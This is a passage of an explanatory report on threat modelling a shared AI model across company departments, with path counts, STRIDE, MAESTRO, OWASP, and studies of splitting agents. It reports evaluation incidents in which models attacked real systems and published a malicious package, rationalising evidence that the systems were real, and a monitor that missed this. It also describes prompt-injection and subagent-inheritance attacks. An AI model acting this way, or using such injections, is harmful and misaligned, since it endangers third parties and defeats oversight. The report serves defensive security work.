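The exact common cause is less clear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real domain. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* quotes Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. But Anthropic's three July incidents came from three different scenarios, and the matching name played a part in only one. The unexpected internet access is therefore a better candidate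 for the common cause, though the matching name explains why models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the same domain.

The companies also describe the fault differently. Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner, while Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access and promises to document each setup more clearly. Meta has given the least detail. In August, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company to explain what the misconfiguration was. The Record notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how far the fault reached.

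### Rare on average, likely in the wrong place

The incidents also show why an average failure rate can mislead when failures cluster in one scenario. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But four of the six runs came from the scenario with the matching name, and all four attacked the same organisation.

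In another of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic later replicated that scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. A company that tests its assistant on thousands of ordinary emails might similarly find a very low failure rate and miss the one kind of email that nearly always makes the assistant fail.

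Anthropic's defences turned out to depend on each other. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but whoever wrote it had assumed that the configuration was correct, so when the configuration was wrong, the prompt was too. In July, Anthropic thought the prompt's false statement had led Claude to mistake real systems for simulated ones. By September, it considered the models partly at fault as well, because they had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real.

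Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state in the prompt what the model may access, and to monitor runs as they happen. A single mistake is less likely to defeat all three measures, but a monitor can share a weakness with the model it watches. A new monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the attack. It read the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and concluded from this that the model was doing no real harm. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions before they run, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

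### Weighing paths as well as counting them

Researchers were measuring attack surfaces long before AI agents. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by their attack opportunities instead of their bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, developed this into a formal measure, with Wing again among the authors. They define a system's attack surface as the triple

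⟨M, C, I⟩,

where M is the set of program functions that take in data from outside or send it out, C is the set of channels through which an attacker can connect, and I is the set of stored data items that both the attacker and the system can use.

Manadhata and colleagues consider it naive simply to count these resources, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. They give each resource a weight,

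damage potential ÷ effort,

and add up the weights separately for M, C and I. A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with. The effort depends on the access rights an attacker must acquire before using it.

These weights matter for a shared agent. The company has 8 sources and 7 sinks whether or not the departments share an assistant, so a simple count of entry and exit points is 15 in both cases. But suppose support's privileges have a damage potential of 1 and finance's have 5. Suppose also that writing to a support source takes an effort of 1, and writing to a finance source takes 5 because the attacker must first pose as a supplier. With separate assistants, the sources have a total weight of

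6 × (1 ÷ 1) + 2 × (5 ÷ 5) = 8.

When one assistant reads everything with finance's privileges, the total is

6 × (5 ÷ 1) + 2 × (5 ÷ 5) = 32.

The weighted measure quadruples, while the number of paths slightly more than doubles. The exact figures depend on invented weights, but the whole increase comes from connecting the inputs that are easiest to write to with the most powerful actions, and those connections seem the right thing to worry about.

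Manadhata and colleagues intended their measure for comparing similar systems and demonstrated it on two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. A higher score means that an attacker can probably do more damage with less effort, not that the system has more bugs. Path counts also work best as comparisons, because they depend on how finely someone divides up the tools. If the company splits its payment tool into one for domestic payments and one for foreign, the shared assistant gains 8 paths but can't do anything new. The same person should therefore list the sources and sinks for every design being compared.

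Later work has refined the weights. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* adds data on known vulnerabilities to the same ratio to produce a score between 0 and 1. This score would probably miss much of the danger in the running example, where no component has a known vulnerability. *ATAG* (2025) instead gives each attack path in a multi-agent system a risk score, so a reviewer can start with the riskiest.

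### What the count gets wrong

The 30 new paths vary greatly in how dangerous they are. One leads from the public inbox to the payment tool, and another leads from a bank transfer's reference text to a help page. The design with 32 paths is reassuring mainly because its six new paths lead to a queue that a person in finance reviews. The design would be much worse if those six paths led to the payment tool, even though the total would still be 32.

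A path may also prove unusable. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) treats the paths it finds in agent software as candidates, and reports one as a vulnerability only after confirming that untrusted data reaches the sink and that an attacker could exploit the path. Data that reaches a sink may still do no harm. The 400-scenario benchmark in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) records whether an attacker's content reached or influenced a sink, but not whether the resulting action was unsafe.

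The count can also be too low. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* describes attacks that need no flow inside a skill. The attacker's text ends up in the command the agent writes to start the skill, and the damage occurs when the computer interprets that command, before the skill has run. If the company's assistant can run commands, that ability is also a sink, but a list of business tools would leave it out.

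Counting endpoints also ignores the number of steps between them, so a path that needs three separate lapses counts the same as one that needs a single careless tool call. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, finds that attackers in real incidents rarely rely on a single flaw and instead combine weaknesses at several stages.

### Guarding a single point

All 56 paths run through one assistant, so a company that shares it can concentrate its checks there. Suppose the company can afford either an ordinary check on each of two separate assistants or one better check on a shared assistant. If every path were equally dangerous, sharing would be as safe as using separate assistants when the better check's miss rate was 26 ÷ 56, or about 46%, of an ordinary check's. If ordinary checks miss 5% of attacks, the better one could miss at most 2.3%. The real requirement is probably stricter,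 because 24 of the new paths lead to finance's tools and a fault in the shared check would expose both departments at once.

Irregular's customers benefited somewhat from sharing a contractor. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, alerted Meta as well, and disabled the affected test. If the three AI companies had used unrelated contractors, each would have had to discover any such fault itself, though some might not have had one. But the earliest known incident was in January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July.

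## How does a threat modeller find the places where compromise can cross?

Counting paths requires a list of sources and sinks, which the running example included. In a real company, a threat modeller must find them, and whatever connects them, by talking to each team and reading each tool's settings. The following procedure does this for two departments.

1. List each department's principals, sources, sinks, stores and credentials.
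2. Draw how data and requests move between them.
3. Mark every component that both departments use.
4. For each marked component, and in each direction, write down what data, authority and saved state can cross, who checks it, and who owns the check.
5. Trace which sources can reach which sinks.
6. Rank the crossings and test them, starting with the worst.

Most of this is ordinary security practice. The third and fourth steps matter most for a shared agent, because someone who reviews one department at a time would skip them.

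### Listing what each side has

Suppose the company still has one assistant for support and finance, with one memory and one payment token. After talking to both teams, the modeller might have this list.

| | Support | Finance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Support workers | Finance workers, finance director | The assistant's own account |
| Sources | Inbox, attachments, contact form, chat window, reviews, voicemail transcripts | Supplier invoices, reference text on incoming payments | – |
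| Sinks | Replies, ticket edits, help pages | Payments, refunds, changes to bank details, exports of records | – |
| Stores | Tickets | Supplier list | Payment records, the assistant's context and memory, its log |
| Credentials | Mailbox login | Bank login | Payment token |

The assistant's memory also counts as a source, since strangers' text can end up in it.

Shared credentials are easy to overlook. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of 20 agents that use the same database password. Nobody can tell from the database log whether a request for salaries came from the HR assistant or the payroll agent, so the modeller has to check each agent's settings to find out which ones share the password.

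An interface can also mislead users. In another of their examples, a dashboard shows two agents in separate panels, although both agents read from the same store. Users would reasonably assume that what they tell one agent stays with that agent.

Some shared stores have nothing to do with AI. Researchers who consulted industry for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents from different business functions on purpose, but that agents working for different employees could still encounter each other through documents, calendars and code. A shared calendar therefore belongs on the list if agents from both departments read it.

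### Drawing the data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows outside parties, processes that act on data, stores that hold it, and arrows that show where it moves. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries. For an agent, it helps to draw an arrow from X to Y whenever text in X can change what Y does or contains. In the running example, arrows run from each of the eight sources to the assistant, from the assistant to each of the seven sinks, and both ways between the assistant and its memory.

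A modeller can easily make the mistake of drawing the assistant only once, inside the company's outer boundary. No boundary then separates it from the payment system, so the modeller sees no reason to check for threats there. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), diagram tools such as Threat Dragon suggest threats from a fixed list, based on the type of each element and the trust boundaries that flows cross. If the modeller omits a boundary, the tool won't suggest the threats that go with it.

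A better way is to draw the assistant twice, once in each department's zone, and connect the two copies with separate arrows for the context, memory and token they share. Each arrow crosses a trust boundary, so the modeller has to account for it.

### Questions for each direction

The answers usually differ by direction. For example, the memory can carry notes about customers and suppliers from support to finance, and these last until someone deletes them. Nobody checks the notes. The memory carries no authority itself, but a note can contain an account number, which finance can then pay using its own authority. The memory can also carry details of refunds and suppliers from finance to support, and these might end up in a reply to a customer. A support worker reads each draft before it goes out, and the support manager decides whether that continues.

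A threat model is more useful if it records the owner of a check separately from whoever performs it. The support manager, for example, might stop the review of drafts to save time, with no reason to know that the review was also the only thing keeping payment records away from customers.

A check may also verify the wrong thing. The payment system checks the token on every request, and the payments team maintains that check, but it only confirms that the token is valid. Nobody is responsible for finding out which department's task the request came from.

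### Tracing paths

A component is **reachable** from another if some route leads to it from there. To find everything reachable from the inbox, the modeller follows each arrow out of it, marks the components at the other end, and repeats this from each newly marked component until none are left to mark. In the running example, this marks the assistant, its memory and all seven sinks.

The modeller can also work backwards from the payment tool to find everything that can influence a payment. Only components found in both searches lie on a route from the inbox to a payment, so the rest can be ignored for that crossing. The search should include arrows that are used at different times, because the route through memory exists even though no single task uses all of it.

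A **cut vertex** is a component whose removal separates the two sides. The assistant is a cut vertex between support's sources and finance's sinks, so one check there can cover every route.

A **minimum cut** is the smallest set of links that, if blocked, would separate a group of sources from a group of sinks. Six links run from support's sources to the assistant and four run from the assistant to finance's sinks, so the minimum cut is those four. But blocking them would stop the assistant from doing finance's work, so this cut is no use to the company.

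Now suppose the company's support and finance assistants still share a memory, and a bridge also carries refund questions from support to finance. Text can get from the support assistant to the finance assistant through either one. Neither is a cut vertex, because removing one leaves the other, so a company that secured only the bridge would still have an open route through the memory. The minimum cut is two links, one on each route, and the finance assistant can still use its tools when both are blocked.

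The minimum number of links to block equals the maximum number of routes that have no link in common. A modeller who has found two such routes therefore knows that blocking one link won't be enough. The modeller can also give each link a weight, such as the amount of legitimate work that would stop if it were blocked, and look for the set of links with the lowest total weight that blocks every route. Standard software can do this even for large diagrams.

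These calculations treat each link as either open or blocked, so a link whose filter misses some hostile text should count as open. They don't account for the order of events or the conditions under which they happen, though model checking can. They also can't find a route if the modeller forgot to draw one of its arrows.

### The register

The modeller records the results in a register, with one entry for each crossing. For the shared assistant, the first five entries might look like this.

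| Priority | Crossing | What could go wrong | Present check | Owner of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context, support to finance | A customer's email leads to a payment | The payment system validates the token but not the task | Payments team |
| 2 | Memory, support to finance | Finance pays an account number that came from an email | None | Nobody |
| 3 | Context, finance to support | A reply contains another customer's payment details | A support worker reads the draft | Support manager |
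| 4 | Token, support to finance | A support worker talks the assistant into issuing a refund | The assistant's instructions | Nobody |
| 5 | Context, finance to support | Reference text on a bank transfer changes a help page | An editor approves the page | Web editor |

The order depends on how much damage a crossing could do, how easily an attacker could use it, and whether anything other than the model could stop it. The first entry is the worst on all three counts, since the company loses money, anyone can send an email, and the only check passes the request. The second could cost just as much, but only if the assistant saves the note and later retrieves it. The fourth requires a dishonest employee, whom the company could probably identify afterwards. The third could reasonably rank above the second if the company holds sensitive customer data.

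### Testing an entry

The modeller should test the checks separately from the model. For the first entry, a tester can use a copy of the system to send a request directly to the payment system, marked as coming from a support task and with a dummy account as the payee. If the payment goes through, the crossing is open, and the company is relying on the model to resist whatever arrives in the inbox.

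Testing the model takes many more runs, because it may respond differently each time. A tester can put a harmless marked instruction in the inbox and count how often the assistant acts on it. If none of n independent runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs with no successes, that upper limit is about 3%, which is too high for an inbox where an attacker can keep trying.

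Testing the second entry takes two runs, one in which the assistant reads the email for support and one in which a finance worker asks about the supplier. A tester who resets the assistant's memory between runs will miss this fault.

In a multi-agent system, testers can also examine how faults spread between agents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, suggest delaying or corrupting messages to see whether other agents notice. They also describe NetSafe, a framework for placing harmful content in some agents and measuring how far it spreads through different network layouts.

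### STRIDE and attack trees

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A threat modeller can go through the list for each interaction in the data-flow diagram, meaning each arrow together with the components at its ends.

When the assistant requests a payment during a support task, there is no spoofing, because the request comes from the assistant, and no tampering, because nobody altered it on the way. Repudiation is a problem, since the log records the assistant but not the person or email behind the request. The request discloses little and doesn't overload anything. The attack fits the elevation of privilege category, because a stranger has gained the power to make payments. But a modeller who looks only at this interaction sees a program using a permission it holds.

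Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, objects that STRIDE does not explicitly consider the effects of several agents interacting, and that it struggles with autonomous behaviour. The objection is fair, but STRIDE's categories seem adequate for this attack. The modeller misses the attack by judging each interaction alone, and can catch it by asking whether the route elevates the privilege of whoever wrote the text at its start.

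An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and divides it into smaller goals. Some are alternatives, joined by OR, and others are all necessary, joined by AND. For a payment to an attacker, part of the tree might be:

(the assistant reads the email AND the model complies AND the token works during support tasks)

OR

(the assistant saves a false account number AND finance's task retrieves it AND nobody verifies it).

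Defeating any one condition in a branch closes that branch, but the company has to close every branch. A tree can easily cross departmental lines because it starts from the harm, but it contains only what the people drawing it think of. Finance workers drawing one alone would probably include stolen passwords and forged invoices, but not a complaint to the support desk. The modeller can fill some of these gaps by adding each route found in the diagram as a branch.

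### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's MAESTRO method, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers. The last column of the table applies these layers to the running example.

| Layer | What it covers | What support and finance share |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents' contact with users and business applications | The assistant and its tools |
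| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | The filter on incoming text |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Performance tracking and monitoring | The log |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines and cloud services that run agents | The server |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits used to build agents | The software that runs the assistant's loop |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stores | The memory and payment records |
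| 1. Foundation models | The underlying models | The model |

The method has six steps. The modeller divides the system by layer, looks for threats within each layer, looks for threats that span layers, estimates their likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and then puts these in place and keeps the threat model up to date. Huang's example of a cross-layer threat is an attacker who breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4), reaches a running agent, and plants false data in its store (layer 2), which then corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1).

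The cross-layer step may miss a crossing between departments. The support inbox and the payment tool could both belong to layer 7, so an attack from one to the other through the assistant may not look like a cross-layer threat. Conversely, Huang's example could happen entirely within one department. MAESTRO is more useful here if the modeller lists what is in each layer separately for each department, then compares the lists. Anything that appears in both lists is either a seam or a possible common cause of failure.

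### The OWASP guide and its proposed extension

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's existing list of agent threats to systems with several agents. *Overview*, the introduction to a playbook based on the guide, explains that MAESTRO complements the list by giving modellers a way to look for threats within and across layers.

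In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed adding 17 classes of threat to the guide. They judged that it did not cover 10 of them and covered the other 7 only in part. Many of the classes concern agents that reason badly or exploit their evaluations, which has little to do with where compromise can cross, but two are closely relevant.

In unsafe delegation escalation, an agent inherits permissions that its role doesn't require. For example, an agent that should only verify others' work might start carrying out tasks itself. In multi-agent context confusion, a single agent works from text produced by several agents with different roles and fails to keep their contexts separate. Something similar happens in the running example when the shared assistant mixes support's text with finance's, although that text comes from people.

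The list also includes harm caused by security measures. A filter might rewrite a database query and drop part of its meaning, so the database returns sensitive data it should have withheld. A company that adds a filter at a seam should therefore give the filter its own entry in the register.

### How much do the frameworks cover?

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security and governance frameworks with a list of threats to multi-agent systems. To make the list, they wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and prompted a generative AI model to find threats in each part. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the final list had 193 main items in nine categories.

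On each item, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, or 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

| Framework | Coverage |
|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
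| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% |

The OWASP entry combines five documents, including threat-modelling guidance that uses MAESTRO. It scored 3 on only 28 items, or 14.5%, so most of its coverage is indirect. Averaged over all the frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism (1.231), data leakage (1.340) and trust exploitation (1.369). Data leakage and trust exploitation include many of the problems that arise when departments share an agent. Even the best-covered category, memory poisoning, averaged only 1.578.

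The study's results contradict its abstract, which says that no framework covers a majority of any category. OWASP averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance, and scores between 1 and 3 can average more than 2 only if over half of them are 2 or 3.

The percentages also depend on how the list divides the subject. Of the five items that no framework covered, three concern particular planning algorithms that a company's assistant may not use, and another is a catch-all for "other" trust exploitation risks, which a framework could hardly address by name. The scores are more useful for choosing which documents to read together than for estimating how many of a company's problems a framework would catch. For instance, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques, scored highest on trust exploitation, so it could supplement the OWASP material.

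### When the other side is another organisation

Suppose the company hires an accounting firm whose agent now makes the payments. The company's support agent sends refund requests to the firm's agent. The modeller can still draw the diagram and trace the paths, but may not be able to inspect the firm's agent, and the company can't change that agent's permissions.

The Australian framework deals with this situation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. An earlier report from the same researchers, Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covered agents governed by a single organisation. The new framework sorts systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

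- Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any check it likes.
- Under **federated governance**, several organisations follow agreed rules and use shared infrastructure, but each governs only its own agents.
- In **open environments**, no central authority governs the agents, and they may know little about each other.

The tier mainly affects the register's last column. If the accounting firm owns a check, the company needs an agreement that the firm will maintain it, test it and report failures. The framework's examples of such terms include duties to disclose and test, technical standards for the agents, and a process for settling disputes. Without such terms, the company would have little more control over the firm's agent than over a stranger's.

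The modeller should also ask who else the firm's agent works for. If it serves other clients, it is a shared agent, and an invoice sent to one of them might affect the company's payments. The company can't trace that route because it begins in another client's system, so the company would have to ask the firm how it keeps its clients separate.

According to the framework, companies may put a system in the wrong tier. A support desk designed for human customers may already receive messages from customers' own agents, which the company doesn't govern. This barely changes the list of sources, since the modeller already treats the inbox as something strangers can write to. But an agent can send and revise messages faster than a person, so an attacker may get many more attempts.

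For systems under singular governance, the framework lists ten risk factors and the conditions in which each applies. Modellers could use these as extra questions in the fourth step. One factor is that models trained for conversations with a single user can't reliably handle several parties in one context. Another is delegation without rechecking authority at each step, which the framework links to confused deputies.

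However, the framework covers only failures that arise between two or more agents, and treats failures of a single agent as background. It therefore mostly leaves out a single assistant shared by two departments, even though that assistant can connect them as effectively as a chain of agents. A company that used only this framework might examine every message between its agents and overlook the shared assistant.

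### Diagrams that go out of date

Agents may find each other while they are running, for example through their A2A cards, so a diagram that names every agent could be wrong within a day.

The modeller can handle some of this by drawing the discovery rule instead of the individual agents. Suppose the finance agent accepts requests from any agent in a company registry. The diagram then needs the registry and one component labelled "any agent the registry may list", with arrows to everything the finance agent would let such an agent do. The diagram may include routes that no current agent uses, but it stays correct until someone changes the rule. If it shows that any listed agent can request a payment, the company should narrow the rule without waiting to see which agents join the registry.

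The registry also needs its own entry, because Huang's list of threats includes attackers who add malicious agents to a registry or alter the details of legitimate ones.

Software can help keep the rest of the diagram current. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a tool that scans source code for agent loops, tool registries, memory systems and channels between agents, and maps them to MAESTRO's layers. A company that ran such a scan whenever its code changed might notice a new payment tool before release. But the scan won't show connections that employees make through a settings page, or which agents find each other later. To find these connections, the company could compare its logs with the diagram and investigate any connection that is missing from the diagram.

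The objection is strongest in open environments, where the company doesn't control the registry. The Australian framework describes two responses. A company can restrict what its agent can do, or it can let the agent deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify this when the agents meet. The identity registers and reputation systems needed for verification are not yet widely established. They are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many and vouches for itself. For now, a modeller should probably treat every agent discovered in an open environment as another source.

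### Do these methods find more faults?

Researchers could answer this directly by planting known crossings in copies of a system, giving different groups of modellers different methods, and counting how many crossings each group found. The coverage study scored what frameworks contain, not what people find when they use them. Three other studies from 2026 are also relevant, but they do not settle the question.

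*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compares two methods on the Agent Payments Protocol. The researchers had built a catalogue of threats using MAESTRO. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, an automated STRIDE tool, five times without giving it any of MAESTRO's terms. A language model judged how many of the catalogue's threats the tool had found, and the researchers also looked for threats that the catalogue lacked. This is a sensible way to compare the two lists, but it doesn't establish whether the listed threats are real faults or whether both methods missed some.

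*From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (2026) presents ASTRAL, a tool that uses a language model to assess the security of systems that combine computers with physical equipment. Fourteen practitioners gave positive feedback on how useful and trustworthy they found it. The evaluation did not measure how completely ASTRAL identified threats, and practitioners may like a tool because they don't know what it missed.

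*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight language models, in 52 configurations, on classifying threats to 5G networks using STRIDE. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small to make the models reliable for threat modelling. Classifying threats is a narrower task than finding crossings, and newer models may do better at it. Still, if a company has a model draft its register, someone who knows both departments should check the draft, particularly for missing shared components.

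## When does splitting the agent help?

If the shared assistant is the most serious risk in the register, the company could replace it with one agent for support and another for finance. This helps if the support agent, which reads strangers' text, cannot influence the finance agent, which can pay people. Some splits don't prevent that influence, and some make misuse easier.

### One call for all the robots, or one each

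The most direct test of splitting is in *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), which used LLaMAR, a system in which a language model controls several robots, in a simulated kitchen. LLaMAR normally chooses the robots' actions with a single model call that contains every robot's observations. The researchers compared this with a separate call for each robot, containing only that robot's observations. All runs used GPT-4o-mini.

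Two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker could add text to what a robot saw, such as a notice that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. The table shows how often Bob did something the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's text | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notice, in Alice's observations only | 3 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
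| Standard notice, in both robots' observations | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Notice written to fit Bob's task, in Alice's observations only | – | 1 of 5 |

Five runs per condition is very few. If separate calls made no difference, all three affected runs in the top row would fall in the shared condition about one time in 12. But the researchers had already run the shared condition five times in an earlier phase, and Bob joined the attack every time. Including those runs lowers the probability to less than 1 in 100. Separate calls also worked with three robots, where neither of Alice's teammates took part in any of five runs.

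In the shared call, text in Alice's observations affected Bob, but text in Bob's never affected Alice. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, which lists Alice first, and recommend putting agents that read untrusted input last. They say the model has already chosen Alice's action before it encounters Bob's text. That explanation seems doubtful, because a model reads its whole prompt before it writes anything. A company should probably not rely on the order for protection.

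Separation did not protect Alice, who still obeyed the notice. She took more actions for the attacker than before, an average of 4.4 per run instead of 0.8, because the model could no longer pass the job to Bob. The two robots together completed 50% of the attacker's goals, down from 90%. In the running example, a split would likewise leave the support agent just as easy to manipulate, and the attacker could still use any powers it has.

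The separate calls closed one route between the robots but left another open, because the robots still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five separate-call runs, the planner put the attacker's goal on Bob's list of subtasks, though Bob ignored it. The researchers then tried 12 new wordings. Eleven of them, tested once each, did not get Bob to carry out the attack. The twelfth described breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. In five runs, this text entered the shared memory every time, appeared in Bob's reasoning four times, and led Bob to break the egg once, after he had finished his own task.

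### A reader and an actor

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a split that a support desk could use. They first tried 22,899 emails from an earlier hacking contest on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini. Each email was written to make an email assistant send an unauthorized message, and 649 succeeded. They then tried those 649 on a pair of agents. The reader could see the emails but had no tool for sending any, and the actor could send email but saw only the reader's summary.

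| Arrangement | Successful attacks, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent, with emails summarized in fixed fields | 92 |
| Reader and actor | 2 |
| Reader and actor, with fixed fields | 0 |

The fixed fields held the sender, the subject, a summary and a list of actions. Dividing the tools prevented most of the attacks, and the fixed fields prevented the rest.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting the agent. The single agent's score is 649 because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded against it, and some might have failed on a second try. More importantly, the attackers wrote their emails to beat a single agent, and nobody rewrote them for the pair. Even with both protections in place, some of the attacker's content still reached the summary in 63.7% of cases, so an attacker who knew about the summary could try to exploit this. The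 paper also gives no figures for how well the pair handled legitimate requests.

Still, the direction of the result is credible, because an agent without a sending tool can't send anything, however persuasive the email is. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar drop with a different form of isolation. In its banking tests, attacks succeeded 51.39% of the time against an ordinary agent and 2.08% against IsolateGPT.

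### When no agent sees the whole task

Splitting an agent can also make a system less safe. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to several kinds of multi-agent system. One of their test sets, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks, including phishing and fraud, for an agent that uses a web browser.

A standalone GPT-4o agent completed 10% of these tasks. The completion rate was 5% when an orchestrator made a plan and handed it to one executor, and 38%, 27% and 31% when the orchestrator divided the work among two, three and four specialists, respectively. Each specialist could perform only certain actions, such as clicking or filling in forms.

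When GPT-4o worked alone, the system refused 75% of the harmful tasks at the planning stage. With specialists, it refused only 40–45%, likely because no agent judged the task as a whole. The orchestrator saw the whole request but concentrated on dividing the work. Each specialist saw only the orchestrator's latest instruction, and an agent told to type some text into a box can't tell that the box is part of a fraud. Adding specialists slightly raised success on ordinary tasks, from 92.9% to between 95% and 98%, so a company that tested only for usefulness would have picked the more dangerous design.

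Other models gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of harmful BrowserART tasks each system completed. The ranges cover three ways of instructing one executor and three numbers of specialists.

| Model | Standalone | One executor | Two to four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3–5 | 27–38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0–3 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0–5 | 2–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0–2 | 1–7 |
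| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11–23 | 34–40 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 29–34 | 35–42 |

For GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4, the differences are a few tasks out of 100 and could be chance. Qwen3-VL became about four times as likely to complete a harmful task, and the rate rose even with a single executor. The danger therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a model recognises harm when it sees only part of the task.

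The pattern also varied with the type of task. On 160 requests for malicious code, every multi-agent version of GPT-4o did worse than the standalone agent, while GPT-5.4 completed none of the requests with any division of roles. On 44 harmful desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% alone, 15.9% with one executor following a plan and 6.8% with four specialists, but each multi-agent result differs from the standalone result by only two tasks.

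### Why the attacker matters

Hagag and colleagues' tests had a different attacker from the email experiment, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In their tests, the attacker is the user, who openly asks the system for something harmful. The defence depends on some agent recognising the request as harmful and refusing it. Dividing the task weakens that defence because it hides the task's purpose from the agents that carry it out.

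In the running example, the user is an honest support worker, and the attacker is a stranger whose text arrives in an email. The defence is to keep that text away from any agent that can make payments. Limiting what the finance agent sees helps here because it can stop an injection from reaching the agent, even though the same narrow context stops a specialist from noticing a fraud.

Hagag and colleagues didn't study injected text, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often a customer's email would get across a split. But if an email takes control of an orchestrator, the agents below it are in the same position as the BrowserART specialists, because they receive small, reasonable-looking requests from a source they normally obey.

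The company also has to consider dishonest staff. Suppose it divided finance's work among three agents, one that looks up suppliers, one that edits bank details and one that makes payments. An employee could ask for a supplier's account number to be changed and request a payment an hour later, and each agent would see a routine request. An agent that saw both requests might ask why the account had changed so soon before the payment.

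### Splits in name only

Two agents with different names and instructions may still hold the same data and powers. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what happens when an agent creates a subagent to do part of its work. It covers three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, with demonstrations on OpenClaw.

An OpenClaw subagent started with a copy of its parent's context, including the chat history. It could fall back on the parent's login profiles, and it had every tool except those for managing sessions. In one demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the subagent a message containing the word, it read out the file, although they had given the rule only to the main agent.

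Cai and colleagues express the fault with sets. Let m(a) be what a parent agent a has in memory, including its context, and let σ(a, b) be the part that it selects for its child b. A child that should inherit only this part must satisfy

m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) ⊆ m(a).

In OpenClaw, the child instead received everything, so m(b) = m(a). If the main agent's context contains hostile text when it creates a child, the child receives that text too and passes it on to any children it creates in the same way.

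Removing hostile text from the parent doesn't remove it from an existing child, which keeps the copy it received when it was created. Corrections the user later gives the parent don't reach the child either. In another demonstration, one subagent shut down another created by the same parent, just because a message told it to. An attacker could use this to shut down a subagent that monitors the others.

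The researchers reproduced the faults with models from five other companies. This is expected, because the framework copies the context regardless of which model it runs. The demonstrations show what the framework allowed, but not how often an attack would work. The researchers gave the instructions themselves and had switched on command-line access, which increases what a subagent can do.

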